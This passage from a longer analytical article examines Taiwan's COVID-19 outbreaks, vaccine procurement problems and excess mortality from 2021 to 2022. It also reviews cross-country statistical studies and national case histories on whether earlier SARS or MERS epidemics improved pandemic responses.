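Yang, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence and successful elimination of SARS-CoV-2 dominant strains*, found a closer connection by comparing 101 Alpha genomes with contact-tracing records. The records showed six early chains of infection around pilots and hotel staff. The viral genome from one person in these chains was identical to those from a Wanhua teahouse worker, another early patient and about three in ten of the local samples from the following weeks.

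Contact tracers found no meeting between that person and the Wanhua patients, so all of them may have caught the virus from an unidentified person. The pilot whose genome the editorial cites belonged to a different chain of transmission. The editorial may be right about that pilot, but the evidence does not rule out the airport clusters as a whole.

The virus also had time to spread before anyone noticed. In mid-February 2021 Taiwan was running about a tenth as many tests per person as Singapore. Lin Hsien-ho of National Taiwan University told the BBC that doctors and hospitals were not alert and that there was "a certain sense of complacency". Taiwan recorded 29 local cases in April and 8,734 in May, according to *Exploring the COVID-19 Pandemic as a Catalyst for Behavior Change*.

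On 15 May the government raised the alert in Taipei and New Taipei to Level 3, and four days later it extended Level 3 to the rest of Taiwan. Entertainment venues closed, restaurants could sell only takeaway food, and no more than four people could meet indoors. The rules did not force people to stay at home, but most people in the two cities limited their activities, as *Air quality changes in Taiwan over the past decades* notes. In late June, Taipei began mass testing after cases rose around a wholesale market. It also moved infected people without symptoms into hotels to keep them from infecting their families.

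Taiwan reached zero new local cases on 22 August. Yang and colleagues credit the restrictions and the testing. Large-scale vaccination began during the same weeks, but daily cases had already dropped sharply by early June, when Taiwan had given fewer than half a million doses. Restrictions and voluntary caution must therefore have caused most of the early decline.

Of the 14,311 local cases in this outbreak, only 244, or 1.7 percent, were linked to health care. In 2003 more than half of Taiwan's SARS patients had caught the disease in hospitals. The two viruses spread differently, so the hospital reforms cannot explain the whole difference, but no hospital had an outbreak like the one at Hoping during SARS.

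### Why Taiwan had so few vaccines

On 15 May 2021, only 1.3 percent of people in Taipei and 0.7 percent in New Taipei had received a first vaccine dose. The Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates officials, later examined how this had happened.

In 2020 planners set out to buy 15 million doses, enough for one dose for a little over 60 percent of the population. They relied on estimates that the virus would stop spreading once 60 to 70 percent of people were immune. They also considered that only 25 percent of the population had accepted a vaccine in the 2009 flu pandemic. When trials showed that people would need two doses, the planners doubled the target to 30 million.

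Other rich governments ordered far more, and earlier. The United States committed US$18 billion in April 2020, before any vaccine had been shown to work. By 30 January 2021 the orders compared as follows:

| Buyer | Doses ordered per resident |
|---|---|
| Canada | 9.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.5 |
| United States | 3.7 |
| European Union | 3.5 |
| Japan | 2.5 |
| Taiwan | 0.6 |

Taiwan signed vaccine contracts with COVAX, an international vaccine-sharing scheme, in September 2020, with AstraZeneca in October and with Moderna in February 2021. The contracts covered 19.8 million doses. But manufacturers supplied their earliest and largest customers first, and European export controls delayed the AstraZeneca doses. By 19 May about 726,000 doses had arrived, enough to give one dose to 3 percent of the population.

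Few people wanted the vaccines at first. Taiwan gave only 58,180 doses between 22 March and the end of April, although the premier and Chen had been vaccinated in public to set an example. In July it gave 6.3 million. The shortage became serious only when the outbreak made people want to be vaccinated, and by then it was too late to order more doses for quick delivery.

The most disputed failure was a failed vaccine deal with the German company BioNTech. Taiwan could not buy the vaccine from BioNTech's partner Pfizer because of how the two companies had divided their markets, so it negotiated with BioNTech and agreed on quantity, price and delivery dates. BioNTech then asked Taiwan to replace "our country" with "Taiwan" in a press release. Taiwan agreed and signed a contract for five million doses on 6 January 2021, but BioNTech never returned it.

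Talks about making AstraZeneca's vaccine in Taiwan had also failed. UDN reported that Chen told legislators the company wanted at least 300 million doses, while Taiwan had hoped to make 100 million.

Foreign governments, including those of Japan and the United States, supplied many of the missing doses. Of the 9.5 million doses that had arrived by the end of July, 5.9 million were gifts. The electronics maker Foxconn and its founder's charity, the chip maker TSMC and the Buddhist charity Tzu Chi together bought and donated another 15 million BioNTech doses, which began to arrive in September. Critics accused the government of obstructing these purchases. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party (2022) denied this and said that manufacturers would not sell to private buyers unless the government promised to protect them from liability.

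Taiwan also approved a vaccine from a local company, Medigen, before a large trial had tested whether it prevented disease. Regulators instead compared the antibodies it produced with those from AstraZeneca's vaccine. They estimated that a full trial of Taiwan's two candidate vaccines would need about 180,000 volunteers, because the virus was so rare there. On 18 July 2021, 18 of the 20 experts who voted supported approval, 15 of them with conditions. A month later the experts rejected the other candidate, whose antibody results fell short. Data from recipients later suggested that Medigen's vaccine protected against severe illness and death about as well as the imported ones, but few countries recognised it.

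By May 2022 purchases and donations came to about 94 million doses, or four per resident. By that September Taiwan had destroyed more than four million. The Control Yuan acknowledged that officials would have faced severe criticism if they had ordered several times the population's needs in 2020 and no outbreak had followed, which helps explain their caution. But an early order insures against an outbreak, and the vaccine shortage in 2021 harmed Taiwan much more than the waste in 2022.

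### The Omicron waves of 2022

Taiwan kept local infections close to zero through the autumn of 2021 while vaccination caught up. In early January 2022 the Omicron variant spread from arriving passengers to workers at Taoyuan airport. Taiwan recorded only 855 local Omicron infections by 4 March, according to *Suppression of the alpha, delta, and omicron variants of SARS-Cov-2 in Taiwan*. The methods used in 2020 could hold back a much more contagious variant for at least two months.

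The government then began to give up containment. It eased some rules on 1 March, citing the features of Omicron, vaccination rates and hospital capacity. In April it relaxed the conditions for releasing patients with mild or no symptoms from isolation. From 5 May, a positive rapid test confirmed by a health professional was enough to count a person in quarantine or isolation as a case, without a laboratory test. The government shortened quarantine for travellers in June and ended it on 13 October.

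Hsieh, Tsai and colleagues (2024) tracked weekly cases and deaths in *Lessons learned from Taiwan's response to the COVID-19 pandemic*. The first wave peaked in late May, when about one in 40 residents became a confirmed case in a single week. A second wave peaked in October at a little over half that rate. Deaths were highest in early June, especially among older people.

The study compared Taiwan with Japan and South Korea up to the end of 2022:

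| | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 65.8 | 61.5 | 45.0 |
| Confirmed infections per 100,000 people | 38,221 | 55,310 | 22,804 |
| Deaths per 100 confirmed infections | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Deaths per 100,000 in the worst week | 5.15 | 4.69 | 1.65 |
| Share of population aged 65 or over in 2020 | 16.1% | 16.0% | 28.6% |

Taiwan had a higher death rate than Japan or South Korea, although it had by far the fewest deaths of the three in 2020. Adjusting for age makes the comparison with Japan worse for Taiwan, because COVID-19 is most dangerous to old people and Japan's population is much older. South Korea had a similar age structure to Taiwan and many more confirmed infections, but slightly fewer deaths per person.

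Hsieh and colleagues suggest that Taiwan's toll was high because the government lacked a clear plan for the transition, so the surge overwhelmed the health system, and because the elderly were vulnerable. Their chronology supports both points, since Taiwan began offering free rapid tests to care homes and to old people living alone on 28 May, around the peak of infections. But the study is descriptive and cannot show how many deaths better planning would have prevented. South Korea also had a huge wave after it eased restrictions.

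### What the delay bought

Almost all of Taiwan's COVID-19 deaths came after the early response for which it became famous. Taiwan had recorded seven deaths by the end of 2020, or 0.3 per million people. By the end of 2022 the total had reached 658 per million, more than 2,000 times as high.

Containment prevented some deaths rather than only postponing them. Most people in Taiwan were first exposed to the virus after they had been offered vaccines. By then, doctors had learned how to treat severe cases and could prescribe antiviral pills that did not exist in 2020. Omicron was also less likely than earlier variants to cause severe illness. Taiwan recorded about nine deaths for every 1,000 confirmed cases in 2020, but fewer than two over the whole period to the end of 2022. Part of this fall comes from rapid tests, which found many mild infections in 2022. But the patients of 2020 were mostly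 travellers and probably younger than those of 2022, which would have lowered the 2020 rate.

Delaying infections did not automatically protect people. Hong Kong, which had also suffered badly from SARS, had fewer deaths than expected early in the pandemic. Omicron was a milder variant, but few people there had been infected before it arrived. *Changes in all-cause and cause-specific excess mortality* estimates that it brought 234 excess deaths per 100,000 people by June 2022, and 928 per 100,000 among the elderly.

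### Excess deaths

Official counts miss people who died of COVID-19 without a diagnosis, and people who died of something else because hospitals were full. Excess mortality includes both, but it depends on an estimate of how many people would have died without the pandemic. *Assessing Excess Mortality of Baby Boomers from the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) projected that number from the trend between 2015 and 2019, allowing for the season and the ageing of the population.

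| Period | Deaths | Expected deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 173,156 | 178,690 | −5,534 |
| 2021 | 183,732 | 179,957 | +3,775 |
| January to April 2022 | 63,735 | 63,628 | +107 |
| May 2022 | 17,409 | 14,722 | +2,687 |
| June 2022 | 21,033 | 14,735 | +6,298 |

In 2020 masks and reduced travel probably prevented some deaths from flu and accidents. Deaths fell further below the expected number that year than they rose above it in 2021, so Taiwan had fewer deaths than expected over the two years. In June 2022 deaths were 43 percent above the expected number. Official COVID-19 deaths account for about 70 percent of the excess in May and June. Lin and colleagues attribute much of the rest to a shortage of health workers, many of whom were infected, though undiagnosed COVID-19 could also explain some of it.

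In July 2022 the CECC cited The Economist's finding that Taiwan had the second-lowest excess mortality in the world, Focus Taiwan reported. Later data made Taiwan's record look worse. *COVID-19 Vaccination Reporting and Adverse Event Analysis in Taiwan* gives an estimate from Our World in Data of 144 excess deaths per 100,000 people by September 2023. That is about 34,000 people, compared with the roughly 19,000 COVID-19 deaths that Taiwan had recorded by late April. The estimate may use a different baseline from Lin and colleagues' study, so the difference between the two is not a reliable measure of excess deaths in the months in between.

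Taiwan still did much better than countries that lost control of the virus in 2020. Frictionless Data's *Excess Mortality* (2023) lists 393 excess deaths per 100,000 in the United States by May 2023, 410 in Brazil and 514 in Mexico. At the American rate, Taiwan would have had about 92,000 excess deaths, nearly 60,000 more than the estimate for September 2023. The comparison is rough, but differences in method can't easily explain such a large gap.

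Taiwan compares less well with other places that kept the virus out. Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, identified five governments that had clearly tried to exclude or eliminate the virus: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. In 2020 and 2021 these five averaged about two fewer age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 than expected, while the other 188 countries averaged 166 more. Wealth and good government explain part of this difference, since the average excess for high-income countries was only 28 per 100,000. Taiwan's running total of excess deaths rose above zero in June 2022, while New Zealand's stayed below zero until April 2023. This suggests that a country could leave containment with fewer deaths than Taiwan had.

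### Whether SARS prepared Taiwan for the wrong problem

SARS gave Taiwan practice in checking travellers, tracing contacts and protecting hospitals, and Taiwan was good at all three in 2020 and 2021. It was worst at the tasks it had not practised during SARS, which ended within months and without a vaccine: buying a vaccine that did not yet exist, persuading old people to take it, and deciding when to let a virus spread.

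The Control Yuan found that controlling the epidemic well had made vaccination less urgent, which affected how much vaccine Taiwan ordered and when. With so little virus around, residents also saw no reason to hurry to get vaccinated. SARS may therefore have indirectly harmed the later response, by making the early response so effective that officials and the public had less reason to prepare for what would follow.

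There is also a good case against blaming SARS. Planners expected little demand for vaccines partly because of Taiwan's last pandemic vaccination campaign, in 2009, which was against a different disease. Countries without a serious SARS epidemic also failed to protect their elderly, many of them in 2020, when they had no vaccine to offer.

The skills Taiwan learned from SARS also gave it time to solve the later problems. Containment lasted for more than a year after the first vaccines became available abroad. Taiwan used part of that time well, vaccinating most of its population before Omicron spread widely, but Lin and colleagues note that a disproportionate share of older people were still unvaccinated. Taiwan's preparation was more incomplete than wrong, because the SARS reforms dealt with the first stage of a pandemic and nobody made an equally detailed plan for the last one.

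### After the command center

The CECC closed on 1 May 2023, more than three years after it opened. That month the government moved COVID-19 from Category 5 of the Communicable Disease Control Act to Category 4 and gave doctors 72 hours to report a case, according to the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *2024 Taiwan Health and Welfare Report* (2024). The special COVID-19 law, which gave the commander wide powers, expired on 30 June.

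The legislature added three articles to the permanent Act that June. They allowed officials to keep paying compensation claims after the special law expired and protected the disease surveillance and warning system as critical infrastructure. Another change in 2023 made it easier for hospitals to qualify as official testing sites. The government kept the basic structure it had built after SARS, including the rules for setting up a new CECC. These amendments did not add the limit on quarantine for contacts that the constitutional court had requested in 2011.

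Reviewers paid more attention to vaccines. In 2021 the Control Yuan announced that it would investigate the aircrew rule, vaccine purchases, migrant workers' rights and the Wanhua entertainment venues, as Hsieh and Hetherington reported in *Minister faces outbreak probe*. Its report on vaccines, which followed final interviews in January 2023, found no breach of procurement law. But it found that the purchase files contained no price analysis, and that the law left officials unsure how far their emergency powers went. Even the special law's broad clause did not clearly cover buying vaccines.

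Staff at Taiwan CDC told the investigators that they were not experts in international negotiation and had depended heavily on volunteer lawyers. They wanted the government to assign experienced trade negotiators from other ministries next time. The Control Yuan recommended clearer rules for emergency purchases, more staff experienced in buying abroad, and contracts that require local vaccine makers to seek international approval. The government had already set aside money in 2021 to develop DNA and RNA vaccines in Taiwan, after the health ministry warned that the local companies' older technology could not easily keep up with a changing virus.

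## Statistical studies of whether SARS experience sped up responses

Nobody can observe how Taiwan would have responded to COVID-19 without the 2003 SARS epidemic, so researchers have compared many countries to see whether those that had SARS reacted sooner to COVID-19 and had fewer deaths. Most use regression, a statistical method that estimates how much an outcome differs between groups of countries after allowing for other differences, such as income or the age of the population.

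Countries that had SARS may also have something else in common that leads to early action, such as heavy air traffic with China. Unless researchers measure that factor and add it to the regression, the estimated effect of SARS experience will include its effect too. This problem, called confounding, is hard to solve here because so few countries had a serious SARS outbreak.

### Who had SARS in 2003

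*Combating the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2020) reproduces in full WHO's final count of SARS cases, which lists cases in 29 countries and territories. Five of them had 98 percent of the cases.

| Place | SARS cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 5,327 | 349 |
| Hong Kong | 1,755 | 299 |
| Taiwan | 346 | 37 |
| Canada | 251 | 43 |
| Singapore | 238 | 33 |
| Vietnam | 63 | 5 |
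| United States | 27 | 0 |
| Philippines | 14 | 2 |
| The other 21 together | 75 | 6 |

A study that counts every country with a SARS case as experienced puts Ireland, Romania and Spain, which had one patient each, in the same group as Hong Kong. Counting only places with SARS deaths leaves ten outside mainland China, five of which had only one or two deaths.

Except for Canada, the places with large SARS outbreaks are also all in East or Southeast Asia. SARS reached them in 2003 because many people travelled between them and southern China, and in 2020 the same travel gave their governments a reason to worry early, whether or not they remembered SARS. Mask-wearing is harder to separate from the effects of SARS, because in Taiwan the habit may be partly a result of the epidemic.

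### Google searches in January 2020

Ru, Yang and Zou first looked at Google searches made between 20 and 31 January 2020 in 178 countries and territories, only 25 of which had confirmed a COVID-19 case by the end of that period. They left out mainland China, where Google is blocked. Google scores the popularity of a search term in each place from 0 to 100, relative to all searches there.

The average search score for "coronavirus" was 9.2. Places where SARS had killed someone scored about 19 points higher than other places, after adjusting for GDP, population, COVID-19 cases, trade with China and continent. There were only ten such places, so the estimate is imprecise, with a likely range of roughly 5 to 34 points. For places with any SARS case, the difference was about 13 points. Searches for "SARS" showed a similar pattern.

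The researchers then excluded Asia to check whether closeness to China explained the result, and the differences remained. But outside Asia, SARS had killed people only in Canada, France and South Africa, with one death each in France and South Africa. In South Africa, "SARS" is also the everyday name of the South African Revenue Service, so many searches for it there were probably about tax. That would not affect the result for "coronavirus", which is the better evidence.

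### How quickly governments acted

To study government action, Ru and colleagues used data on 142 countries from 1 January to 10 May 2020. They followed each country from its first confirmed case until it adopted the strictest version of a measure, such as closing all schools. Their model estimates the chance that a government will adopt the measure on a given day, and how much this chance increases as cases rise.

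Governments became more likely to act as cases rose, and the increase was steeper where SARS had killed people. Each figure in the table is converted from the paper's results and gives the factor by which the daily chance of action increased when cases rose about 2.7-fold.

| Measure | Countries without SARS deaths | Countries with SARS deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Closing all schools | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Closing non-essential workplaces | 1.4 | 3.8 |
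| Cancelling public events | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Limiting gatherings | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Restricting movement inside the country | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Closing the border to travellers | 1.2 | 2.1 |

All six differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. When the researchers counted any country with a SARS case as experienced, five of the six differences became smaller, and those for public events and internal movement were no longer significant. The paper also gives its results as percentages, such as a 114.51 percent stronger link for school closures, but these are hard to interpret because they come from dividing one multiplier by another.

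The model measures how strongly governments reacted to rising cases, which is not quite the same as how early they acted. It also includes a term for the difference between the two groups when cases were near zero, but the paper does not report it, so readers cannot tell how many cases it took before the SARS countries became more likely to act than the others.

The test also leaves out most of what Taiwan did. It starts at each country's first confirmed case, which in Taiwan came on 21 January, so it excludes earlier measures. It counts only the strictest version of each measure, so it also excludes travel alerts in clinics and home quarantine.

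*Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2021), the version published in *Management Science*, added evidence that people in countries with SARS experience complied more with distancing rules. In those countries, early searches about the virus were also associated with deeper stock market falls, which suggests that investors took the news seriously. Ru, Yang and Zou attribute the whole pattern to an "imprint", a lasting memory of an earlier shock that shapes later decisions.

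An index by Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Effective COVID-19 Control*, comes closer to measuring timeliness. They rated seven places in Asia on 18 kinds of measures, including several that Ru and colleagues did not examine, such as quarantine, masks and the creation of a national task force. They scored each measure for strictness, then reduced the score according to how many cases the place had confirmed by then. A measure introduced after 20 cases kept 80 percent of its score, and one introduced after 100 cases kept nothing. They then averaged the results.

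| Place | SARS cases in 2003 | Timeliness score |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 1,755 | 62.4 |
| Taiwan | 346 | 55.9 |
| Vietnam | 63 | 53.9 |
| Singapore | 238 | 50.1 |
| Japan | 0 | 42.4 |
| Mainland China | 5,327 | 4.2 |

South Korea was the seventh place. Without mainland China, the scores fit the idea that SARS experience made governments faster. Mainland China had by far the most SARS cases and the lowest score. The comparison is unfair to it in one respect, because the new virus appeared there and infected many people before anyone could identify it. Japan had no SARS cases but scored only eight points below Singapore.

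The researchers chose these places because they had generally responded well or in unusual ways and had dealt with earlier epidemics. The index therefore cannot show how the places differed from countries without such experience. It also depends on how much each place tested, and the researchers acknowledge that the limit of 100 cases is arbitrary.

Taiwan ranked second for timeliness but second from last for strictness, with an average strictness score of 52.1 out of 100 between January and May. Mainland China had the highest average, 74.2. Taiwan's rankings fit its approach of taking small steps early.

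People and governments in the places SARS hit hardest probably reacted sooner than most others. The evidence is strongest for public attention in January 2020, when few of the countries had cases of their own. Neither study reports how many days sooner they reacted, and neither can separate the effect of remembering SARS from the effect of the laws and agencies that governments created after it.

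### Deaths in 2020

The link between SARS experience and fewer COVID-19 deaths is much less certain than the link with faster responses, although acting sooner should save lives. Ru and colleagues compared countries over the two months from 11 March 2020 and found that those that had SARS deaths had fewer confirmed COVID-19 cases per person and fewer deaths per case. They did not adjust for age, testing or any other factor.

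*Global ecological analysis of COVID-19 mortality* (Pablos-Méndez, Villa and colleagues, 2022) covers reported deaths up to the end of 2020 in countries with at least a million people. It defines "the West" as the European Union, the United States and Canada, and "the East" as WHO's South-East Asia and Western Pacific regions. The median country in the West had 684 deaths per million people, compared with 6.0 in the East.

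This gap is weak evidence about SARS, because many Eastern and Western countries had cases in 2003. The study counts 12 of 18 Eastern countries and 10 of 27 Western ones as having had SARS. WHO's list suggests that the ten were Canada, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Romania, Spain and Sweden. Several of these were among the countries hit hardest by COVID-19 in 2020.

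The study's regression is a better test. It covers 133 countries and adjusts for median age, obesity, democracy, political stability, the strictness of the government's response and the timing of stay-at-home orders. Countries with SARS cases in 2003 had about half as many COVID-19 deaths per person as otherwise similar countries, with a likely range of 15 to 72 percent fewer. These estimates assume that the paper uses base-10 logarithms, which fits its other figures. Older populations, more obesity and more democracy were associated with more deaths.

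SARS experience had no clear association with deaths until the researchers adjusted for the other factors. Many countries with SARS cases were rich and had old populations, which could have hidden a real benefit in the unadjusted comparison. The model may also understate the effect of SARS experience. If that experience saved lives by making governments act sooner, comparing countries that acted at the same time removes part of the benefit.

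A more serious problem is that neighbouring countries often have similar outcomes for reasons that a model leaves out, so a dozen countries in one region provide less evidence than a dozen scattered around the world. When the researchers corrected for this, their best estimate stayed the same, but the likely range widened to between 81 percent fewer deaths and 23 percent more. SARS experience was the only factor that lost statistical significance.

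Pablos-Méndez and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a "social memory" of SARS helped people and governments respond faster. They think it unlikely that immunity from SARS protected people, since very few had caught it and their antibodies did not last long. They also warn that undetected deaths may have been more common in the East, which would exaggerate the gap between the two regions.

Chang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries*, reached a firmer conclusion. They compared 99 countries in each week from 22 January to the end of 2020 and averaged the weekly estimates. They measured SARS experience by the number of cases, so Hong Kong counts for more than Ireland. They left government responses out of the model because responses both affect the number of COVID-19 cases and depend on it.

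Countries with more SARS experience tended to have fewer COVID-19 cases and deaths, after the researchers controlled for about 20 other national characteristics. They estimated that an increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of variation, here between countries) in SARS experience was associated with about 34 percent fewer weekly deaths. SARS experience, population, tourism, happiness and technology were the five factors that explained most of the differences in cases.

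The paper's very small margins of error probably make the result look more certain than it is. Deaths in one week closely follow those in the week before, so 50 weeks of data on the same countries are not 50 independent tests. At least three quarters of the 99 countries had no SARS cases, so the estimate depends on fewer than 25 countries.

In the model, higher happiness also correlates with more deaths, and greater religious diversity with fewer. Chang and colleagues offer possible explanations for both, but these factors, like SARS experience, may partly reflect other differences between regions. The researchers describe their results as correlation, not causation.

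In the first seven weeks, up to 11 March, countries with more SARS experience instead had more COVID-19 cases. Chang and colleagues suggest that this was because their sample included mainland China. The answer can therefore depend heavily on when a study ends.

### How the definition changes the answer

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Why were some countries more successful than others*, found no general benefit from experience. They studied 80 countries and measured the years of life lost to COVID-19 by 6 January 2021, which gives more weight to the deaths of younger people. They counted a country as experienced if it had recorded SARS, MERS, Zika or Ebola, as more than half had. In their regression, experience was associated with more years of life lost.

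The studies differ in other ways too, but the definition of experience is an obvious reason for the disagreement.

| Study | What counts as experience | Places that qualify | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ru and colleagues | Any SARS case | 28 of 178 | More searches; stronger reaction on four of six measures |
| Ru and colleagues | Any SARS death | 10 of 178 | More searches; stronger reaction on all six measures |
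| Pablos-Méndez and colleagues | Any SARS case | 28 | Fewer deaths, but not significant after correcting for neighbours |
| Chang and colleagues | Number of SARS cases | Fewer than 25 of 99 | Fewer cases and deaths |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues | Any SARS, MERS, Zika or Ebola | About 46 of 80 | More years of life lost |

The broadest definition of epidemic experience is probably too broad to test whether SARS prepared countries for COVID-19. Mosquitoes spread Zika, so fighting it gives a government little practice in tracing contacts or protecting hospitals from a respiratory virus. Chile, Panama and Argentina count as experienced because of Zika, and all three lost many years of life to COVID-19.

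Chen, Liu and colleagues also sorted countries by combinations of five conditions: experience of past epidemics, speed of response, age, population density and income. They measured speed by the number of days until a country took any of nine steps, such as closing schools or controlling international travel. Japan and Croatia acted quickly without experience and lost few years of life. Britain, Spain, Sweden and Greece counted as experienced but acted late and lost many years of life. The researchers conclude that a fast response "always works well", whether or not a country has experience of past epidemics.

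Britain, Spain and Sweden had only ten SARS cases between them in 2003, and no deaths. Their slow response to COVID-19 suggests that a few imported cases do little to prepare a government, which fits the stronger results that Ru and colleagues found for places with SARS deaths. It is not evidence against the idea that a serious epidemic prepares a country, because none of the three had one.

The studies only tentatively support the claim that SARS experience reduced deaths in 2020. The direction of the effect depends on what counts as experience, and the estimate from Pablos-Méndez and colleagues is no longer statistically significant once it accounts for neighbouring countries. None of the four studies covers deaths after early January 2021, so they miss the Omicron waves of 2022.

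### Preparedness scores

Besides memories of the epidemic, SARS left Taiwan with laws, stockpiles and a command center, so a measure of such preparations might predict outcomes better than a record of past cases. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scores countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. WHO also runs a voluntary review called the Joint External Evaluation.

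*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) found that countries with higher preparedness scores on either measure tended to have more COVID-19 deaths per million, though the correlations were weak. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022), most published attempts to check the index against COVID-19 had concluded that it failed.

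Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, ran a larger test with data from 177 countries up to September 2021. They used estimates of infections and deaths corrected for under-reporting, and adjusted for age, income, altitude and other background factors. None of the 12 preparedness measures they tested was meaningfully associated with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

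Later work gives more support to the preparedness scores. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) found that better-prepared countries recorded a larger share of their deaths, which made them look worse by comparison. After the researchers corrected for this and for age, a score ten points higher was associated with about 10 percent fewer deaths in the first 300 days, with a likely range from about 20 percent fewer to no difference.

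The end date also affects the result in Goldschmidt's *The Global Health Security Index* (2022), which examined major EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher preparedness scores had more deaths per person. The link had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had fewer deaths. Preparedness may therefore have helped more with later tasks, such as vaccination, than with the first wave.

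These scores can't settle Taiwan's case because the index doesn't score Taiwan. They also measure a country's formal capacities better than how quickly its officials will use them.

### Trust and island geography

Bollyky and colleagues found that infection rates were more strongly associated with trust and corruption than with preparedness. Rates were lower in countries where people trusted each other and their government more, and where the government was less corrupt. If these links were causal, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level everywhere would have prevented about 40 percent of infections worldwide (range 24 to 51 percent), and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented 13 percent. *A practical agenda for incorporating trust into pandemic preparedness and response* (2024) calls the two kinds of trust the best explanation for lasting differences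 between similar countries.

Trust in government does not seem to explain the association between SARS experience and fewer deaths. The association became stronger when Chang and colleagues added trust and the number of COVID-19 tests to their model. But that version covered only 91 countries, so the change may partly reflect which countries it left out.

Geography is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation, because Taiwan and Singapore are both islands. Boyd and colleagues also compared 48 islands with 145 other places. After adjusting for age, islands averaged 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2020 and 2021, while the other places averaged 194. Among islands that banned all foreign arrivals, longer bans were associated with fewer excess deaths. In the other places, the length of the ban had no clear link with deaths.

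Boyd and colleagues found no link between deaths and how quickly a place imposed such a ban, on islands or elsewhere. This measure of speed leaves out quarantine and partial bans like those Taiwan used in January and February 2020. The benefit of longer bans was no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for corruption, which they could do for only 19 islands. Well-governed islands may have done many things better.

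Seven of the 193 places had fewer deaths than expected over the two years: Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados, Iceland, Japan, Mongolia, New Zealand and Taiwan. All except Mongolia are islands. Four of the seven had no SARS cases in 2003, and Taiwan is the only one where SARS killed anyone.

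## Countries that learned from an earlier epidemic and countries that did not

New Zealand and Taiwan both had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, although only Taiwan had been through a serious SARS epidemic. Regressions are of little use for comparing two such countries, but national histories can show what each government changed after an earlier epidemic, if it had one, and how much of that still worked in January 2020.

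Histories can also mislead, because anyone who knows how a country fared can find something in its past that seems to explain the result. The most useful cases are therefore countries that had a serious earlier epidemic and still responded badly to COVID-19, and countries that responded well without having had one.

### Hong Kong, Singapore and Vietnam after SARS

Hong Kong had more SARS cases than anywhere else outside mainland China. One resident caught the virus while visiting a friend on the ninth floor of the Hotel Metropole, where the doctor from Guangdong had spent a night. The resident then infected 143 people at the Prince of Wales Hospital, according to Braden and colleagues. The epidemic killed 299 people in a city of about seven million, and in 2004 the government set up a Centre for Health Protection to take charge of infectious diseases. In 2020 Hong Kong scored highest for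 timeliness among the places in Asia that Chen and colleagues rated.

Singapore, where SARS killed 33 people, also moved early. Like Taiwan, it had a body to coordinate its ministries before it confirmed its first COVID-19 case. On Chen and colleagues' strictness scale, Singapore and Hong Kong scored above 40 before 23 January 2020, while mainland China scored far lower.

Vietnam's SARS epidemic was much smaller. A business traveller who had stayed at the Metropole entered the French Hospital in Hanoi, and staff there began to fall ill. Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor, sent his colleagues some of the first detailed descriptions of the disease. The government quarantined the hospital's staff and contained the outbreak after 63 cases. Urbani caught SARS and died on 29 March 2003.

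In 2020 Vietnam and Singapore again tried to find and contain as many cases as possible, an approach that *SARS-CoV-2 Wave Two Surveillance in East Asia and the Pacific* describes as highly successful. Vietnam did this with modest means. *An exploration of the political, social, economic and cultural factors* points out that it ranked 50th on the Global Health Security Index, while the United States and Britain, which ranked first and second, did far worse in the early months. Vietnam's experience with SARS may explain its success, but so may its one-party government, which could close districts and confine people with little organised opposition.

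All three places later had outbreaks in situations that SARS had not prepared them for. In April 2020 the virus spread through Singapore's crowded dormitories for migrant workers. Vietnam had a deadly wave of the Delta variant in 2021, before it had vaccinated most of its people, and Hong Kong's Omicron wave of 2022 killed many unvaccinated old people.

### South Korea after MERS

South Korea faced three dangerous coronaviruses in 17 years, which allows a comparison that the other cases do not. In 2003 it had three SARS cases and no deaths. In May 2015 a man came home from the Middle East with MERS, a related disease that kills about a third of the people known to have it. The virus spread through hospitals, infected 186 people and killed 38. The government angered the public by refusing at first to name the hospitals, and it eventually quarantined about 17,000 people.

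South Korea afterwards added spare isolation beds, rooms equipped for dialysis and ventilation, and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly, according to *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19. The country also changed its epidemic law so that investigators could use phone and bank card records to trace patients' movements. It detected its first COVID-19 cases in January 2020 and soon had a system for finding and isolating infected people. A large outbreak around a church in Daegu followed in February, and South Korea brought it under control without a national lockdown.

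South Korea did badly against MERS in 2015 and well against COVID-19 in 2020. The reforms it made after MERS explain the improvement better than its distance from China, which had not changed, although the country also changed government in 2017 and may have improved for other reasons. SARS had affected South Korea only lightly in 2003 and had apparently done little to prepare it for MERS. The country made the reforms only after MERS had killed people in its own hospitals.

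### China's reporting system

China clearly failed in 2003, when WHO heard about SARS three months late. Braden and colleagues write that provincial officials in Guangdong either did not recognise how serious the epidemic might be for the world or failed to report it. The first laboratory investigations also wrongly identified a type of bacteria as the cause. However, Braden and colleagues rate China's response after its leaders accepted the danger as among the most aggressive and effective anywhere.

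After SARS, China trained more epidemiologists, improved its laboratories and strengthened mandatory reporting. It built a national online system so that hospitals could report infectious diseases directly to the central authorities instead of through each level of government.

This system did not produce an early public alarm in December 2019. The news leaked, and police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang for his messages to former classmates.

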